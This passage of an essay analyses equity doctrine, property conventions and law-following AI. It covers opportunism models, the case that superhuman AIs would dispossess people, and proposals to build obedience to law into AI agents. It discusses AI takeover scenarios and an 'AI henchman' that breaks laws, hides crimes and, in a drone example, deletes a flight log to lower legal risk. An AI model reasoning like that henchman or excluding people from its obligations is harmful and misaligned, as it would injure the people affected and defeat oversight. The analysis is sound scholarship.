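Suppose a garage wall stands a foot over the boundary. Courts used to order such structures torn down almost automatically. If demolition would cost the builder $50,000 and the strip of land was worth $1,000, the neighbour could demand nearly $50,000 to leave the wall alone. Smith explains that fear of such demands can also lead builders to take wasteful precautions. Courts therefore became more lenient toward honest mistakes. A builder who crossed the line in good faith, and who would lose far more from demolition than the neighbour would gain, may be able to keep the wall and pay for the strip.

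A developer whose neighbour refuses to sell could exploit that leniency by building over the line on purpose, pleading hardship and getting the land for $1,000. Courts guard against this by denying leniency to anyone who knew where the line was. Courts in Illinois, Rhode Island and Utah have said that a deliberate encroacher may have to remove the structure however great the hardship. The developer would then lose $50,000 and the strip. Both builders broke the same rule, but the remedies differ because only the developer knew where the line was.

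Smith finds the same pattern elsewhere. In open-range country, ranchers aren't liable when their cattle stray onto unfenced land, but they are trespassing if they drive the cattle there. Landowners may fence their own land, but a court can forbid a fence built only to annoy a neighbour. Judges also watch for abuse by the apparent victim. If someone buys a nearly worthless plot next to an accidental nuisance just to threaten the polluter with an injunction, Smith thinks the court should refuse the injunction.

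An AI that searched for the cheapest way to get a piece of land would probably find the lenient remedy and include its price in the plan. But it would also know exactly where the boundary was, and under this doctrine that knowledge counts against a builder. The better an AI understood the rules, the harder it would be to present its crossing as an honest mistake.

### The safety valve model

Ayotte and colleagues ask when a court should override a contract to stop an opportunist, given that other opportunists can abuse the override. In their example, a builder promises a homeowner granite from a particular manufacturer. The version below uses the default settings from their simulations for the percentages and for the value and cost of the work, which are treated here as thousands of dollars. The other amounts are illustrative.

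The homeowner values a good kitchen at $50,000, and it costs the builder $20,000 to build. The contract can name the granite but can't describe every stone that would be just as good. In 15 percent of cases the granite is unavailable, and an honest builder installs an equally good substitute. If the kitchen lacks the named granite, the contract entitles the homeowner to $30,000 in damages. A court can check which stone the builder used, but not whether the named one was available.

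Ordinary homeowners can see whether the kitchen is good, but finding out whether the stone matches the contract costs them $6,000. Homeowners with a good kitchen would expect to win only $4,500 (0.15 × $30,000) by investigating, so they don't. Those with a bad kitchen investigate and win, so the builder would rather spend $20,000 on good work than lose $30,000. Every homeowner gets a good kitchen and nobody sues. The contract has a gap, but the simple formal rule still works well because nobody takes full advantage of it.

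Now suppose that 20 percent of homeowners are opportunists, who can identify the stone at no cost and sue over every substitute, however good the kitchen. Builders can't tell which homeowners are opportunists, so they add the expected cost of these suits, 0.2 × 0.15 × $30,000 = $900, to every price. Every homeowner pays $20,900, but opportunists expect to get $4,500 back, at the ordinary homeowners' expense. If opportunists made up more than half of all homeowners, no amount of damages would work, because an amount large enough to make builders fit good substitutes would also make it worthwhile for satisfied homeowners to investigate and sue.

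Some builders are opportunists too. If courts refused damages whenever the kitchen seemed as good as the one promised, such a builder could charge $20,000 for a worthless kitchen, spend $5,000 making it look good in court, pay no damages and keep $15,000. With enough builders like that, homeowners would stop paying for quality, and the market for good kitchens would collapse.

Ayotte and colleagues' answer is to use the override only as a safety valve. The judge accepts the builder's defence only when the homeowner appears to be an opportunist, and otherwise enforces the contract as written. Suppose the judge identifies the type of homeowner correctly 70 percent of the time. The faker then has to pay whenever the judge takes the homeowner for an ordinary one. Fakers stay out of the market if

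*D* ≥ (*H* − *F*) / [(1 − *q*)*s* + (1 − *u*)*q*(1 − *s*)].

Here *D* is the damages, *H* is the cost of honest work, and *F* is the cost of faking it. The share of opportunists among homeowners is *q*, the judge's accuracy is *s*, and *u* is the chance that the granite is unobtainable. The numerator is what a builder saves by faking, and the denominator is how much more likely a faker is than an honest builder to pay damages. With these figures the fraction is $15,000 / 0.611, or about $24,500, so damages of $30,000 are enough to deter faking.

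| When the judge overrides the contract | Price an honest builder must charge | Faker's total expected cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, if the work looks good | $20,000 | $5,000 | Fakers take over |
| Only against apparent opportunists | $20,270 | $23,600 | Fakers stay out |

The safety valve reduces the cost of opportunist lawsuits from $900 a kitchen to $270. Some cost remains because the judge sometimes mistakes an opportunist for an ordinary homeowner. The opposite mistake is worse for the victim. An ordinary homeowner with a fake kitchen would have a 30 percent chance of being mistaken for an opportunist and getting nothing.

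The result depends on the judge's accuracy and the cost of faking. If the judge did no better than a coin toss, the damages needed to keep fakers out would rise to about $30,900, so $30,000 would no longer be enough. If faking cost nothing but the judge kept the original accuracy, the damages needed would be about $32,700. A capable AI could plausibly make faking both cheaper and harder to recognise. Larger damages would help only against someone able to pay them.

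Ayotte and colleagues conjecture, with support from simulations, that courts should use the override more when contracts are more incomplete, judges are more accurate, or more claimants are opportunists, and less when there are more potential fakers. AI agents might work for both claimants and fakers, so these results alone can't show whether courts should widen the override or narrow it.

### Late judgment compared with precaution

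In an appendix to his 2010 paper, Smith compares equity with a precaution, which is a form of prior control. Suppose two parties can share a surplus of 100 equally. The more sophisticated one can manoeuvre to get 80 percent, but doing so shrinks the total to 90. It would get 72 instead of 50.

A court could deter this with a penalty, but fear of a mistaken penalty also discourages honest dealing. If that fear costs the parties a tenth of the penalty, then under Smith's formula the penalty must be just over 23, and the fear costs them about 2.3. Judging after the fact is then better than any precaution that costs more than 2.3.

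This calculation assumes that the court always catches the opportunist, but Smith's paper also allows for "devious" actors, who manipulate the rules and escape detection. If the court caught half of the opportunists, the penalty would have to be about 49, and the chilling cost would be 4.9. If it caught one in ten, the penalty would have to be 440 and the chilling cost would be 44, nearly half of everything the parties had to share. At one in twenty, no penalty would work, because raising it would hurt an honest party as much as a cheating one. The case for precautions, even expensive ones, would therefore be much stronger if an AI were good at hiding what it had done.

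### The charge of arbitrariness

The 17th-century lawyer John Selden complained that equity varied with the conscience of whoever was Chancellor, as if the standard foot were the length of the Chancellor's own foot. The complaint is serious because people can't plan around contracts and titles that a judge may later set aside as unfair.

Contract scholars still argue over *Jacob & Youngs v. Kent* (1921), in which a builder installed Cohoes pipe instead of the Reading pipe named in the contract. The two were of equal quality, and replacing the pipe would have meant tearing down much of the house. Judge Cardozo sided with the builder. Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott, who favour enforcing contracts as written, think his ruling interfered with what the parties had agreed. Ayotte and colleagues think the ruling can be read as stopping a homeowner from using a technicality to extort money, though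 they admit the facts are obscure. They also accept that a clear term should displace equity when the parties had the particular problem in mind.

Schwartz and Scott argue that strategic behaviour is unlikely to be a large problem if courts that stick to the text are right more often than not. Ayotte and colleagues reply that opportunists arrange their conduct so that the court's errors favour them, so the cases they bring aren't a random sample. This objection would be stronger for a superhuman optimizer, which could choose its cases far better than any lawyer. But judges also make errors when they use discretion, and an optimizer could exploit those too.

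Smith agrees that a general power to do the right thing would undermine the rule of law, but he argues that equity's own doctrines kept it narrow. After a confrontation with the law courts in the early 17th century, the equity courts developed limits on their own power, and they later adopted a form of precedent. They act only in response to warning signs, and their orders bind particular people, so other people can still rely on the ordinary rules.

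They also generally give way where a statute has dealt with the problem. In *Indigo Realty Co. v. Charleston* (1984), owners had sold land to a public authority under threat of compulsory purchase, and the authority then dropped its project for lack of funds. The owners wanted to buy the land back at the price paid six months earlier. Smith thought the authority had behaved shabbily, but the owners couldn't get relief in equity because a statute already specified the remedies.

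This answers Selden well for traditional doctrine, but it describes present-day courts less well, since Smith himself complains that many American judges have replaced the old limits with open-ended balancing tests. His evidence that equity targets opportunists is also indirect. He relies on how well the theory fits the overall pattern of doctrines and cases, and he says the best mix of law and equity is an empirical question that scholars can approach only through analogy, evolutionary arguments and rough guesses.

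Equity can also stay narrow only while opportunists are fairly rare. Smith recommends a separate, vaguer regime when sophisticated actors are few but each does severe damage. If AI agents handled most people's contracts and lawsuits and looked for every advantage, judges would have to use equity routinely. In the kitchen example, raising the share of opportunist homeowners from 20 to 90 percent would double the damages needed to keep fakers out, to about $50,000. Equity could still work, but ordinary people would more often face the uncertainty that Selden complained about.

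### What a court would need to restrain an AI

A court could restrain an AI in this way only if it learned of the act, understood it, had power over the actor and could still repair the harm. Most of these conditions are easily met in Smith's examples, where a neighbour can see the wall and a homeowner knows when a kitchen is bad. But if an AI took a tiny amount from each of a million accounts by some technically legal means, perhaps none of the owners would notice, or lose enough to sue.

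To understand the act, a court has to find out what the actor knew. A survey or a neighbour's protest may show what a human builder knew. With an AI, the court would also have to decide whether to consider what the system, its developer or its user knew. Judges can partly avoid these questions by treating the breach of a clear commercial custom as evidence of bad faith, but that doesn't help when an AI does something so new that no custom covers it.

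Power over the actor has traditionally meant the threat of fines and jail. While an AI is someone's property, a court can direct its orders at the owner. This works as long as the owner can control the AI and still has something to lose when the court rules. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court held that federal courts may not freeze a defendant's unrelated assets before judgment in a suit that seeks only money. Smith thinks the defendant was behaving quite opportunistically and that a freeze would have fitted the traditional purpose of equity.

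Courts of equity have never relied on judging after the fact alone to deal with harm that can't be repaired. The 19th-century judge Joseph Story considered injunctions the only solid protection against such harm, and an injunction can prevent it only if the court acts in time.

The law of trusts goes further. A trustee controls property for someone else's benefit and has many chances to profit from it unnoticed. Smith explains that courts therefore forbid self-dealing in advance, rather than judging afterwards whether each deal was fair, and that their rule is broad enough to prohibit some harmless transactions. A superhuman AI that managed people's affairs would resemble a trustee more than a neighbour with a garage, since it would know far more than the people it served and could easily hide an abuse. The equitable tradition would therefore support restricting such an AI beforehand as well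 as judging its actions afterwards.

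## The case that a superior AI would leave people outside the convention

Everyone regards a trustee who steals from a helpless beneficiary as a thief, because the beneficiary is still an owner. Sceptics doubt that AIs would regard people as owners once the AIs no longer needed them. These sceptics can accept that AIs would want secure property for themselves while still expecting people to end up with none.

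The AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their argument has four premises:

1. A single AI may come to dominate all others, and it would need no convention with anyone.
2. If several AIs share power, they can respect each other's property without respecting people's.
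3. AIs can check each other's trustworthiness in ways that people can't join.
4. People lack the leverage to demand a place in the arrangement.

If one AI dominates, the rest of the argument is unnecessary. If none does, the other three premises together still leave people unprotected.

### One AI or several

Yudkowsky and Soares call it a hard question whether a single AI would win. A breakthrough could put one AI so far ahead that it controlled the world before any rival caught up. Several AIs might instead build a joint successor to pursue a combination of their goals, or merge their minds to avoid losses from competing. Yudkowsky and Soares also count any number of copies working toward the same goal as one AI. By that definition, millions of running systems could be a single party with nobody to make a convention with.

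Assadi accepts much of this, making an exception for a single AI that suddenly outgrows civilization. In Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi extended the exception to a well-coordinated society of AIs that pulled ahead just as fast. Assadi put the chance of extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10 percent even if AIs had property rights, largely because of this scenario, and at perhaps twice that if they didn't. On this premise, the two sides mainly disagree about how likely such a sudden lead is.

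### The farmer and the hen

Suppose two AIs agree to leave each other's things alone unless they have negotiated a trade. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for the AIs to add that most of the Earth belongs to people. An AI might not need to worry that robbing people would make it look like a thief to the other AI, just as you wouldn't expect a farmer who takes eggs from his hen to rob you next.

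The illustration counters Assadi's appeal to the fear of precedent. A robbery alarms witnesses only if they think the robber might treat them the same way. Simon Lermen's *On Owning Galaxies* (2026) makes a similar point about nations, which honour international law partly because war would be worse for them. AIs might recognise each other's property for the same reason, but people wouldn't be parties to their agreement.

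Human legal systems have maintained exclusions like this for generations. In the American South before the Civil War, enslaved people could own nothing in law, while slaveholders bought, mortgaged and inherited property with confidence. Until the late 19th century, an English wife's movable goods generally became her husband's. The owners these systems protected didn't stop investing for fear that they would lose their own rights next. This is good evidence that a legal system can keep property secure for some people while denying it to others.

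Hanson would reply that people, unlike hens, would already own property recorded in the same land registers and share ledgers that AIs used. His essay on *Overcoming Bias* made safety conditional on AIs using one law among themselves and with people. A closer comparison would be a man who empties the bank account of a neighbour with dementia. The victim could do nothing to him, but anyone who found out would call him a thief and watch their own account. To treat people like hens, AIs would first have to exclude human property rights from a system that also recorded their own. Slavery shows that a legal system can contain such an exception, so Hanson's condition protects people only as long as AIs don't rewrite the law.

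Assadi's reply is that AIs will differ from one another. In the interview, Assadi imagined three grades of AI, with people below the weakest. If the stronger grades robbed people, the weakest AIs would see that they could be next. Filan objected that the weakest AIs would still be doing useful work, so the others could dispossess only the useless. Assadi answered that those AIs would probably become obsolete one day while still holding savings. They would then be in the same position people had been in, so they should not want a rule that lets others dispossess the useless.

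An elite that never expected to become obsolete would have less to fear. Filan described one that did 60 percent of all work while weaker AIs did the other 40. Assadi thought that if the elite robbed people, the weaker AIs might respond with something like a general strike. But the elite could take over their computers and run copies of itself on them, a temptation that human conquerors never had. The weaker AIs might threaten to wreck the machines first. Neither speaker claimed to know whether they could, which would depend on how well the elite had secured the hardware.

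Filan also suggested testing the argument against how people treat pigs. People today may face more capable successors, yet they don't spare pigs to set a good precedent. Assadi answered that pigs observe no rule against killing, and that most people have never considered how AIs might judge them, whereas AIs will certainly know that stronger AIs are coming. Filan replied that even among people who work on AI risk, vegetarians seem to be a minority, though a larger one than in the general population. Assadi said the argument might be a reason to become vegetarian again. Filan had no survey to support his impression about vegetarians, and pigs have never shared a legal system with people. Still, the comparison suggests that expecting a stronger successor does little by itself to make anyone kinder to the weak.

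### Deals that people cannot check

Fear of precedent also matters only if AIs must judge each other by past conduct. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to have better methods. An AI might inspect another's mind to see whether it planned to steal, or redesign itself so that others could easily confirm its honesty. Other AIs would then learn nothing from its robbing people that they couldn't learn more reliably by checking directly. Two AIs could also supervise the building of a third that both trusted to represent them. People couldn't join such a deal because they couldn't design a trustworthy mind themselves or tell an honest design from one meant to cheat them.

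Assadi doubts that inspection will work so well, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves and AIs may gain little by sharing their internal parameters. But in the interview, Assadi agreed with Filan that researchers can already see more of what happens inside an AI than neuroscientists can see inside a brain. Even without perfect transparency, AIs could rely less on precedent if they could judge each other more accurately by inspection than by how each had treated people. People might hire AIs to do the inspecting, but they would then need to know that those AIs were on their side.

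Assadi also argues that parties who coordinate better with each other needn't end their simpler arrangements with others. A man who sells ice cream on the beach doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure or its software, and might not even after ten years of lessons, yet Amazon doesn't take his cart, and he takes part in the kinds of commerce he understands. The comparison supports the value of shared law, but the seller doesn't rely on Amazon's restraint alone, because a government stronger than Amazon protects them both.

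Filan thought that AIs might develop forms of cooperation as far beyond people as trade is beyond ants. Katja Grace had argued that people would gladly hire ants for jobs such as cleaning the insides of pipes if ants could understand an offer. People can understand offers, but perhaps not the ones that AIs would find worth making. Filan thought it very unlikely that humans had already made every major leap in coordination. Further leaps could help Assadi's case, since an AI that had made one would have to worry about being left behind at the next. It would fear precedent least if it believed that it had made the last leap.

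### Leverage and the city of mice

Suppose somebody founds a city whose laws give most of the property to ordinary mice. The mice make the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it, and the human residents must obey. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with almost all the power. Nobody could say when the revolution would come or what the next constitution would be, but an arrangement so far out of line with the residents' abilities wouldn't last. They expect the same of a world in which superhuman AIs are supposed to treat people as the owners of nearly everything.

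Power might also shift without anyone openly breaking the law. Lermen expects that a very capable AI could get people to sign away their property in a legally binding way. If AIs could vote, they could also tax land according to what it would earn as a site for computers. A small flat might have room for several hundred racks of servers, and its human owner would hold valid title until the tax came due but could never pay it.

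Trade offers little protection to a party that the other side can rob. The LessWrong post *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that nobody needs to pay for what they can take or compel. Salib and Goldstein avoid this problem by confining their proposal to AIs that would lose a lot in a war. Assadi thinks people might still be able to inflict some losses, as insurgents have often done against much stronger armies. Filan added that people could do more damage as the AIs' possessions became more valuable, unless the AIs also guarded them much better.

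The very old and the very young are a harder problem for the sceptics, because they keep property they could never defend. Guardians and courts protect an infant's title to a house, and hardly anyone proposes to confiscate the savings of people over 90. So a convention can cover owners who have no leverage of their own.

But these owners have advantages that people might lack among AIs. Young adults expect to grow old, and most have parents they care about. When the Nazi state began murdering disabled people in 1939, protests by families and clergy helped push Hitler to halt the central programme in 1941, though the killing continued less visibly. An AI will never become human, though it might expect to become obsolete and so have a similar reason to protect less capable owners. Any affection it had for people would have to come from something other than family ties.

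### Titles that survived and titles that didn't

Both sides appeal to history. Lermen cites the Aztecs, whose gold the Spanish took because they could. Assadi answered in the interview that conquerors seldom take everything. By Assadi's account, the Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, the city of Tlaxcala kept some of its land, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept theirs throughout British rule in India and lost it only in 1948. The Mongols planned to kill the population of northern China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them that taxing it would pay better.

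In these cases the conquered had something to offer. Local nobles made a country easier to run, the Tlaxcalans had fought on the Spanish side, and Chinese farmers paid taxes. These examples support the case for trade better than they support Assadi's claim that owners would be safe even if nobody needed their work.

The United States treated two groups of landowners very differently around the same time. Thomas Jefferson wanted Native Americans to take up modern farming so that they could live on perhaps a tenth of their land and be pressured into selling the rest. Assadi calls the plan economically rational but does not call it just. The Cherokees did adopt modern farming and a government much like the American one. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. The federal government still drove most of the Cherokees out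 in 1838, and thousands died.

The heir to the Fairfax estate in Virginia was a British subject, and the state had granted part of his land to somebody else. In 1813 the Supreme Court upheld his title under the Jay Treaty of 1794, which let Britons keep their land in the United States and Americans keep theirs in British territory. Virginia's highest court refused to comply, and the Supreme Court overruled it in 1816. The heir had the backing of Britain, a powerful country, and the treaty that protected him also protected Americans.

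Assadi argues that expelling the Cherokees was a mistake even in selfish terms, because it taught other tribes not to trust American offers and made later wars worse. The precedent did real harm to American interests, but as the sceptics would expect, the trust it damaged was that of other tribes, and white landowners went on trusting their own deeds.

The treaty that ended the Mexican-American War in 1848 promised to respect the property of Mexican landowners in California, but an 1851 law made them prove their claims. They won 604 of 813 cases, but proceedings took 17 years on average, and many owners had to sell land to pay their lawyers.

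Assadi warns about a sudden meeting with a far more advanced society that has its own laws. This fits Tasmania, where Aboriginal people lost nearly everything, though their descendants live there today. It fits Germany in the 1930s much less well, because German Jews had been full citizens with the same property law and technology as their neighbours. The Nazi state stripped them of their businesses and homes, and other Germans bought many of these cheaply while keeping their own property.

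Assadi attributes such cases to irrational ideology, which an AI interested only in paperclips wouldn't have. Assadi also cites the pastor Martin Niemöller, who at first had no objection to discrimination against Jews and became a dissident when the regime turned on Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his congregation. The precedent spread, as Assadi's theory predicts, but Niemöller recognised the danger too late for the first victims.

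In these well-known cases, shared law made expropriation harder but didn't prevent it. The owners who fared best were those whom someone powerful had a continuing reason to protect, as taxpayers, allies or subjects of another state. A handful of cases can't show how often defenceless owners keep their property.

### Which line AIs would settle on

AIs that wanted secure property could protect every legal owner, or only parties able to retaliate. Protecting every owner has a practical advantage, because anyone can look up an owner in a register, while the ability to retaliate is hard to measure and changes over time. Under the narrower rule, an AI that fell behind its rivals would also lose its protection when it needed it. AIs could avoid both problems by protecting all AIs and no people, since being an AI is as easy to check as ownership and no AI could lose that status. Hanson's condition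 that a single law cover AIs and people would rule this out.

Whether an AI should rob people or leave them alone depends on how it rates its own future risk. In the earlier case, people own 1 percent of all wealth, and an AI loses by seizing it if the precedent adds more than about 1 percentage point to its own chance of losing everything. If the AI has a 50 percent chance of someday being unable to defend itself, and robbing people would raise the risk to defenceless owners by 5 points, its own risk rises by 2.5 points and it should leave people alone. If AIs were confident that nobody would extend the precedent to them, the risk to defenceless owners might rise by only half a point. The AI's own risk would then rise by 0.25 points, and it would gain by robbing people.

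Even a line that most AIs preferred could fail if a few crossed it. Filan imagined that each AI had a 0.5 percent chance of trying some expropriation, and that one attempt would give the others less reason to hold back. If 200 such AIs acted independently, the chance of at least one attempt would be about 63 percent. Assadi agreed that a chain reaction was possible, but thought that AIs might police each other to protect the system, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land.

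Policing of this kind works only if others learn of a breach in time to respond. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers a future in which civilisation has spread across galaxies. If an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, those in neighbouring galaxies might not find out for millions of years, so the threat of later punishment would do little to protect any owner there, strong or weak.

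A convention that protects people as well as AIs would be most stable among many AIs of differing ability, none of which could be sure of keeping its rank or reliably read the others' intentions. If a few AIs could verify each other's plans and expected no stronger successors, they would learn almost nothing about their own safety from seeing one of them rob people, and they could leave people outside the convention indefinitely.

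## The case for building obedience to law into the AI

An AI that respects people's property only out of fear of a precedent, a judge or the loss of a trading partner has no reason to continue once that fear is gone. The sceptics expect AIs to lose it when they become strong enough. A fourth group of writers would keep human law as the standard but build obedience to it into the AI, creating what they call a law-following AI.

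This proposal shares Hanson's aim that people and AIs live under one law. Hanson hoped that people could then stop worrying about what AIs value, but under this proposal they would still have to worry, because developers would have to give the AI a settled commitment to obey the law.

### The bad man and the internal point of view

In "The Path of the Law" (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes suggested studying law from the viewpoint of a bad man, who cares only about what will happen to him if he acts. The homeowner who weighed a $2,000 gain from a garage against an expected loss of $4,800 reasoned this way, so he keeps off his neighbour's land only while the expected loss from crossing the boundary exceeds the gain.

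The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought this picture left out how most people use rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagined an observer who had watched a traffic signal for a while and could report only that cars would probably stop when it turned red. For the drivers, the red light is a reason to stop, and they criticise anyone who drives through it. Hart called this attitude the internal point of view. A driver can hold it without thinking the rule is morally right or the light sensibly placed, and will stop even at an empty junction at three in the morning, when the chance of a fine is close to zero.

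In *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that sanctions alone will not restrain AIs that outperform people, because owners may resist building in costly penalties, people may be unable to disable a stronger system, and punishment may not motivate it. Kolt sees a possible solution in what H.L.A. Hart called the internal point of view, which means accepting the law as a standard for one's own conduct.

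Kolt illustrates the problem with a scenario from the security researcher Bruce Schneier. Someone gives an AI all the world's financial information and all its laws, then tells it to make as much profit as it legally can. Schneier guesses that it would find many new ways around the rules, including some that people would never notice because they couldn't understand them. An AI that only avoided illegal acts could still use all of these. Kolt suggests that an AI with the internal point of view might respect the spirit of a law as well as its wording. It would then check beforehand whether a plan defeats the purpose of a rule, as Smith's judges do afterwards. Respect for a law's spirit is much harder to specify than a refusal to commit crimes.

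### What the AI would refuse

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest version of the proposal. It mainly concerns AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer. Such an agent serves a principal, the person or organisation that gives it instructions. The paper compares the law-following AI with another kind of loyal agent, which it calls an AI henchman, that breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal.

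A competent AI henchman would obey most laws most of the time, like a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit. It would be more useful to a criminal than a human accomplice would be, because it wouldn't betray its principal for a lighter sentence and its memory might be erasable. It might also hide its crimes from its principal, who could then honestly deny knowing about them. O'Keefe and colleagues expect a market for henchmen, because every legal constraint makes an agent a little less useful to whoever is paying for it.

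A law-following agent would refuse illegal orders, and it would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. If criminals told it to extort money from people who had just made a fortune in cryptocurrency, it would decline. In an example from Boeglin, if you asked it to book a cheap hotel room, it would do so, but not by hacking the booking system or harassing other guests until they cancelled.

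O'Keefe and colleagues care most about obedience to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law. They care much less about jaywalking, and they don't insist on perfect obedience to every law. They also accept that an agent may sometimes have to do things that could turn out to be illegal, because the law is often uncertain.

### Duties without rights

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs property and contracts so that they have something to lose. O'Keefe and colleagues would impose duties on AIs and leave open whether AIs should have any rights. They propose making an AI agent a "legal actor" without having to treat it as a legal person. The law would attribute actions to the agent itself and could judge whether those actions violate its duties.

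The law already separates rights from duties. Small children and people in a coma have rights but few or no duties, because they can't reason about what they owe to others. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that it makes sense to give duties without rights to an AI that can follow legal reasoning but may have no interests to protect. We blame the stabber and not the knife, but if a knife could detect that someone was about to use it for murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require that it do so. The one historical precedent they find for duties without rights is slavery, which they reject as a model. They add that once AIs are economically important, it may be hard to keep withholding rights from them.

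Many offences require a state of mind, such as knowing that a statement is false, and people disagree about whether an AI can know or intend anything. The paper offers several ways around this. Courts could infer an agent's intent from its instructions, training and written reasoning, much as they infer a person's intent from circumstances. Developers could also design agents to avoid the outward act itself. An agent that never makes a false statement while trying to obtain someone's property can't commit that kind of fraud, whether or not it can know or intend anything.

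### Why suing the owner may not be enough

The law could instead make owners pay for harm their agents cause, as employers pay for wrongs their employees commit at work. O'Keefe and colleagues would keep such liability but not rely on it where the stakes are high. A victim may be unable to find out what a deceptive agent did or prove that it caused the harm, and the owner may have too little money to pay.

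Their main worry is government, where the law often shields officials and the state from lawsuits. In one of their examples, a prisoner needs daily medicine to save his eyesight. The warden, annoyed by a disrespectful remark, forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine, and the prisoner's sight is permanently damaged. Even if the state is immune from lawsuits, he could sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state would probably cover the damages. If an AI ran the prison and did the same thing, he couldn't sue it, because it isn't a "person" under the statute. The staff wouldn't be liable because the AI deceived them, the state would still be immune, and there would be no judgment against a warden for the state to cover, so the prisoner would have no remedy.

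A statute could close a gap like this, and one proposal would let people sue the government for harm done by its AI henchmen. But money wouldn't restore the prisoner's sight, and a warden that refused to forge the note would have prevented the injury.

In August 2025 more than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge. According to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), they disagreed about whether liability would give private companies adequate incentives. Some thought it could, with rules adapted from employer and corporate liability. Others pointed out that insurers will pay many of the claims, so liability makes companies more careful only if insurers can price the risks accurately or help reduce them. Insurance doesn't seem to have done this for cybersecurity. Few participants disputed that liability would deter a government's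 AI agents less than it deters human officials, who can go to prison and have reputations to protect.

### Testing agents before they start work

Governments already build some obedience to law into corporations and armies. O'Keefe and colleagues note that states charter corporations only for lawful purposes and can dissolve those that repeatedly break the law. Directors who intentionally make a company break the law violate their duty to the company, and soldiers must disobey some unlawful orders even when the president gives them.

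The paper proposes that AI agents be tested on how reliably they follow the law, and that they reach a minimum score before being deployed in sensitive government jobs. The proposal is more tentative for private agents, since a licensing system could slow innovation and restrict personal freedom. A milder rule would make developers disclose which laws they tell their agents to follow and how well the agents do in tests. The paper also suggests letting people cancel contracts that an AI henchman talked them into, and designing AI chips that run only certified agents.

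This is prior control, but more of the agent than of its separate acts. An official would examine the agent before it started work, and the agent would then check its own conduct at its own speed. This would avoid the burden of having an official approve every action, which made prior control impractical for ordinary property boundaries. The whole arrangement would, however, depend on that examination.

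The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave, told them to comply with applicable laws. Kolt observes that the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 doesn't list legal compliance among its hard constraints. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that in principle every AI's constitution could be required to begin with a common section that overrides the rest. Kolt proposes that law could be that section.

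### Law as a coach

Boeglin thinks this debate treats law too narrowly, as a way to judge an AI's misbehavior. An AI could also learn from law how to behave well. For centuries judges have dealt with agents who misunderstand instructions, serve the wrong person or take shortcuts, and their solutions are available in writing.

Boeglin divides the problem of getting an AI to do what people want into four parts. The AI has to stay under control, know whose wishes to serve, work out what those wishes are, and observe ethical limits. Different bodies of law are relevant to each part. The duty of loyalty, for instance, would keep an AI assistant from choosing a worse hotel because its developer earns a larger commission there.

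Suppose an office robot is told to move boxes quickly, and nobody mentions the vase in its path. Courts read an implied term of reasonableness into most contracts, so the robot should go around the vase even if that takes longer. Custom largely determines what is reasonable, but courts can reject it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court found it unreasonable to send out tugboats without radios, although most tugs didn't carry them. An AI that learned from such cases would learn both the convention and when judges were willing to overrule it.

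Developers who can build in obedience to law could presumably build in good values too. O'Keefe and colleagues still argue for law, because people disagree about values and don't trust developers to choose them. In early 2024 Google's Gemini depicted German soldiers of 1943 as racially diverse, because Google had tuned it to show a range of people, and many users took this as evidence that the company was imposing its politics. Elected legislatures have a better claim than developers to set limits for everyone. Law, unlike ethics, also has recognised sources and a procedure for settling disputes about its meaning. Boeglin adds that developers can use law's many decided cases to train the AI and grade the results.

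These are good reasons to prefer law as a training target, but they don't make the training easier. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods give no strong guarantee that an advanced AI will follow any set of constraints, including legal ones.

### A survey drone over a garden

Cases where the law is vague best show how such an agent should behave. Suppose a surveying firm asks an AI agent to map a roof with a drone. The cheapest route crosses the garden next door at 15 metres for two minutes, with the camera running. No statute sets a minimum height for the flight, no court in the area has ruled on anything similar, and no one has asked the owner. A route at 60 metres would be legally safer but cost $150 more.

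O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict how a court would decide than to use its own best reading of the law, because predicting the court's decision ties the agent's judgment to a human authority. They worry that an agent relying on its own reading could reach very unorthodox conclusions, and that many agents acting on such conclusions could unsettle the legal order.

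For the drone, the agent would have to reason from cases in other jurisdictions. *Causby* suggests that height, frequency and interference with the use of the land all matter. In the MBR Acres case, an English judge saw no interference in a brief flight at about 50 metres, while another English court restrained drone operators partly because of what they did with the footage. A single pass at 15 metres is also brief, but it is much lower and records a family's garden. Suppose the agent estimates a 40 percent chance that a court would find the flight unlawful at 15 metres, and a 5 percent chance at 60.

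A henchman would instead use the same estimate, a 40 percent chance of losing in court, to calculate the firm's expected loss. If there is only a 2 percent chance that the neighbour notices and sues, and losing would cost the firm $5,000, the expected loss from the low flight is 0.02 × 0.4 × $5,000 = $40. That is less than the $150 saved, so the henchman flies low. If deleting the flight log would halve the chance of losing a suit, the expected loss would drop to $20, and the henchman would delete it.

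A law-following agent leaves the 2 percent out of its decision. It predicts how a court would rule if it heard the case and knew all the facts, so deleting the log doesn't change the answer. A 40 percent chance of wronging the neighbour is hard to reconcile with a good-faith effort to obey the law, so the agent takes the higher route or asks the neighbour for permission. A considerate surveyor would ask anyway, and consent would remove most of the doubt.

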